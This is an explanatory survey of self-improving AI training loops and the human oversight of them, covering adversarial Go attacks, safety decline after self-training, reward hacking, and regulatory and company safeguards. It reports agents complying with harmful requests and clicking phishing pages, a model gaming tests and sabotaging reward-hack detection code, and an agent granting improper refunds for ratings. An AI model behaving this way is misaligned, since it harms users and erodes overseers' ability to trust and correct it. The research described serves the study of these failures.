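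For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), researchers trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. Its best-known attack was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

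Ordinary self-play provides little training signal for fixing such a weakness. If the dangerous position arises in one self-play game in 100,000, correcting the mistake can raise the win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. The program's usual opponent is also a copy of itself, which hasn't learned to set the trap.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs: training the program on hand-made examples of the trap, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to avoid particular examples without learning the general idea.

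The same thing could happen to a coding agent that generates its own bugs. Its success rate would rise on the kinds of bugs it generates, but that score wouldn't measure how well it fixes other kinds.

### Learning from experience, or spending what people supplied

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton are optimistic about such loops. They argue that copying people can't take an agent beyond what people know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They say experience doesn't have these limits, because a better agent can attempt harder things and learn from the results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs from people and generated 100 million more.

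They also want rewards to come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of the agent's proposed actions. A person who fails to recognise a good idea will rate it low, and the agent will learn to avoid it. On this view, many of the stalls in the table result from small models, short runs and limited environments. The block-pushing results support this, since practice helped the robots far more than extra human demonstrations did.

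The opposing view is that a loop only uses information it has already received through its starting model, its tasks and its checker. Training makes rare successes reliable until few rare successes remain, and then the loop needs new information from outside. The trivia experiment is the clearest example, because practice cannot teach a model a date it has never encountered. Yue and colleagues' results with many attempts per problem also support this view, as do the plateaus in all six methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

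In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and still depend on outside benchmarks. They propose that fully autonomous improvement requires a system that can simulate its own workings and the effects of changing them. Their mathematics concerns programs that can rewrite themselves completely, a much more ambitious goal than getting better at a task. SGS kept improving for 200 rounds without either ability.

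*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how both views can be partly right. Processing a fixed source can't create new information in the strict mathematical sense, but it can make information usable. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is very hard. A model could therefore write any number of factoring problems with known answers and learn from trying to solve them. The rules of chess and the axioms of mathematics also imply far more than anyone can see at a glance, so even if a loop in these fields adds no information, that may tell us little about how good the model can become.

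Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of self-play as Absolute Zero and estimated how much learnable structure each round's data contained. The amount rose and fell instead of growing steadily. They recommend that agents look for outside material suited to their current ability, and that the model's size or thinking time increase as the tasks become richer. They acknowledge that their measure of learnable information is new and not yet widely tested.

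The difference between the two views matters most where success is hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The longest successful loop in the table fits this description because it worked on formal proofs, which can be verified. J-Zero's gains in creative writing suggest the gap may not be permanent, though other language models graded the writing.

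Some open-ended work is also hard to turn into a task. Chen and colleagues separate judging a research proposal from deciding which questions are worth asking. Researchers can test how well models judge proposals, and in one test of 1,099 proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. A better checker doesn't help with deciding which questions are worth asking, because an agent can solve every problem correctly and still be practising for a goal that no longer matters.

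## What unattended retraining means for human oversight

An agent's score on its tasks doesn't show whether it still refuses harmful requests after hundreds of updates. Several studies that tested this found that self-improving agents usually became less safe, even when they trained on nothing harmful.

### Safety before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that had trained with Absolute Zero, which practises only on short programs. All four responded less safely to harmful requests than before training. When the researchers repeated the training on two 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

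One study examined an agent that had learned to use a computer by practising tasks based on its own failures. Before this training, the agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing pages, but afterwards it carried out those instructions and clicked on the pages.

The damage was hard to repair. One 7B model gave safe responses to 59.5% of test requests after self-training with Absolute Zero. A short course of safety training raised this only to 62.75%, still below its original level.

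These before-and-after comparisons don't show that self-written tasks were the cause, because *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals. But a developer who fine-tunes a model once can add safety examples and test the result, whereas an unattended loop can repeat the damage every round.

Safety also fell when the weights stayed fixed. A 480-billion-parameter coding model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, and 54.4% after three rounds of collecting notes on software repairs. Telling it to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

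### Why harmless practice makes agents less cautious

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why harmless notes have this effect. The researchers had agents collect notes from ordinary web tasks, then gave them harmful ones. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, they replaced the notes with instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks each agent carried out.

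| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused the decline in safety. The notes covered how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them, and agents that consulted more notes at a time behaved less safely. Safety did not recover in tests of up to 800 steps.

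Retraining on successes probably has a similar bias toward compliance. A refusal never passes a test suite, so every trajectory the suite selects shows an agent doing what it was told. OEL trains a model to act as if it still had its notes, which could make this bias persist after the notes are removed.

Adding refusal examples to the notes kept the agents safer, but they completed fewer harmless tasks. Someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, which a task score can't determine.

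### Must an isolated loop become unsafe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no group of agents can keep improving, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once. In one experiment, copies of Qwen3-8B acted as proposer and solver for 20 rounds. The researchers tested them with 50 harmful requests, adding text designed to break down refusals. The average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. Accuracy also fell on questions that invite common misconceptions. The model was easy to attack from the start, so the additional loss of safety was modest.

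The theoretical argument treats a loop as isolated if each new version depends only on the previous one, with no fresh information about what people consider safe. Information theory then gives

I(safety standard; next version) ≤ I(safety standard; current version)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The loop can keep or lose information about the standard, but it can't gain any.

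Examples of safe behaviour in rare situations may be missing from a round's training data by chance, just as a rare method can disappear when a model retrains on its own solutions. This argument assumes that a behaviour becomes less likely when the data contain nothing similar.

The paper's conclusion that safety will typically decline depends on that last assumption, since the inequality would also hold if safety never changed. Still, the argument shows that an external checker may offer no protection. In a loop like SGS, Lean can confirm every proof without giving the model any information about harm.

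### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking may affect more than the task where a model learns it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed those cheats. One cheat ended a program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass.

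When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks remained.

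Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting all helped. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but other misconduct fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that the model no longer associated cheating with being a bad agent.

Later studies support parts of this result. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misconduct rose in models that learned to reward hack but not in those that never did, and that inoculation prompts nearly removed the difference. Training a model on documents that said reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour did not have the same effect, although the model defended that belief in debate. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on almost every task with an inoculation prompt and on almost none after it was removed.

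Inoculation prompting would be hard to use in a loop like Composer's, which trains the model while it works for customers. Cursor would have to either add the message permitting cheating to real requests or train the model on different prompts from the ones it had answered.

### Approving a system that keeps changing

At Composer's top rate of one new version every five hours, the model being tested would be about 67 versions out of date by the end of a two-week evaluation (14 × 24 ÷ 5). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models as of that summer and judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low but not negligible. The report appeared in late October with an outside review by the evaluator METR. Two months is a reasonable time for such work, but a five-hour loop could produce 288 versions in 60 days.

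Testing each version only against the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful test requests, and each update lowers its true refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. Chance makes the measured difference between two versions vary by about one point, so the change would be too small to detect. After 67 updates, the model would refuse only 88.3%, a drop that would be easy to see in a comparison with the original model.

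Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates, it will raise about three false alarms over 67 versions, and someone has to investigate them.

Other changes are sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent that kept notes on past conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so an evaluation at round 50 would have found no sign of the problem. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings.

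### What people can keep outside the loop

People can keep control of several parts of a loop without supervising every update.

Held-out tests, which come from outside the loop, can reveal problems that training measurements miss. When R-Zero's test accuracy declined over 15 rounds, Wang and colleagues found that four internal signals, including entropy and the spread of rewards, gave no clear warning. But such tests are hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues note that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and that human evaluation can't keep pace with a growing system. They recommend automatic evaluation, but people then have to check that as well.

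*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues that occasional human review can act as a veto only if it is independent of the model, its reward and the source of its tasks. The paper recommends testing the model's behaviour, trying to fool the evaluator, and checking whether self-written tasks leave out rare but important safety cases. Keeping the evaluator fixed can limit improvement, however, since J-Zero improved more when its judge was trained too.

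Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the research they surveyed, an automatic signal guides training but people still audit the results and decide what to deploy. Very few systems skip this human review, although companies may have unpublished ones that do.

Human review covers only a small part of the loop's output. Reading 1% of the 26,584 attempts at the targets in one SGS round, at five minutes each, would take about 22 hours. If one attempt in 1,000 contained a serious problem, the reviewer would have a 23% chance of seeing an example. Reviewers can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

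*The Devil Behind Moltbook* proposes but does not test comparing agents regularly with the original model and restoring an earlier version if they have changed too much. Useful learning also moves a model away from the original, so a strict limit would discard some improvements. Restoring a model doesn't recover files that its agent has deleted or recall messages it has sent.

*SEA-Eval* (2026) recommends using system permissions and isolated computing environments to enforce limits on what may change, since an agent's own safeguards can change as it learns. It adds that nobody has a principled way to decide how much access an agent should have at each stage.

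OpenAI announced similar controls in November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company trains its most advanced models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects a connection. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That could limit the harm from an agent that is attacking another system, but it wouldn't help with a gradual, unnoticed loss of safety. The company's new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

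### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, that keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. Developers must also take measures to deal with any such feedback loops.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documents. A system can therefore keep learning within these limits without a new approval for every version.

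These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not count as high-risk. Developers of large general-purpose models have other duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the EU's code of practice and a Californian transparency law.

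The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical AI. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The agency's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect each other.

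If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Updates must stay within the plan and pass its tests. For example, a company might retrain its stroke-detection program on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the program's accuracy stays above an agreed level.

Both systems approve limits on future changes as well as the current version. This approach suits a product with one measurable purpose. Such a plan is harder to write for a general agent. Cursor might have set a minimum success rate for Composer's edits, but it would also have needed to foresee that the model would learn to make broken tool calls.

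### Company thresholds for self-improvement

The leading AI companies' safety policies focus on a model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

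The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had two levels. A model reached the first if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. The second required AI progress to speed up so much that effective computing power grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 distinguishes a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress from one that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost.

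A model in a retraining loop could lose much of its safety without approaching any of these thresholds. Absolute Zero's 7B models can't run a research laboratory, yet they became less safe within 200 steps. The policies address the danger that AI development will become too fast to control, while tests like Shao and colleagues' measure how a particular system changes as it learns.

The companies' 2026 statements also mainly concern AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control of AI. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic says that AI can't yet develop its own successor and may never do so, and that the company would support an international pause under certain conditions. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that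 by September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision.

OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and plans an automated researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents already do three days of work for every day OpenAI's human researchers do, and that the company's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists keeping people in the self-improvement loop among the company's goals.

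### Strict limits or existing bottlenecks?

The case for strict limits rests partly on speed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told the Associated Press that AI research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. If people wait for clear evidence of danger, they may have little time to respond.

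Companies also have reasons to judge their own systems leniently. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only risk category without an outside evaluator in the safety report for GPT-5.5. It calls for more precise definitions and for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has since proposed limits that would apply to several companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that a company that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and said this weakened its competitive position. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or how a company would pass it.

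Others expect existing bottlenecks to slow these loops. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI's capabilities and will set the pace of its effects. Chen and colleagues say people are still involved in choosing research directions. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that companies have for years used models to help build their successors, and that earlier attempts to automate this brought minor improvements but no large creative leaps. The stalls in R-Zero and SSR also suggest that many loops run out of useful practice. On this view, strict limits could hold back useful and fairly predictable systems, such as theorem provers, because of a risk that may develop slowly.

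Those bottlenecks offer less protection against changes in an agent that people already use. A hospital may take years to adopt a new kind of AI, but a software company can update its existing customers' software within hours. An agent's behaviour may also keep changing after its abilities stop improving. Training continues to alter the weights after the scores level off, and the agents that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested became less safe even though their weights didn't change.
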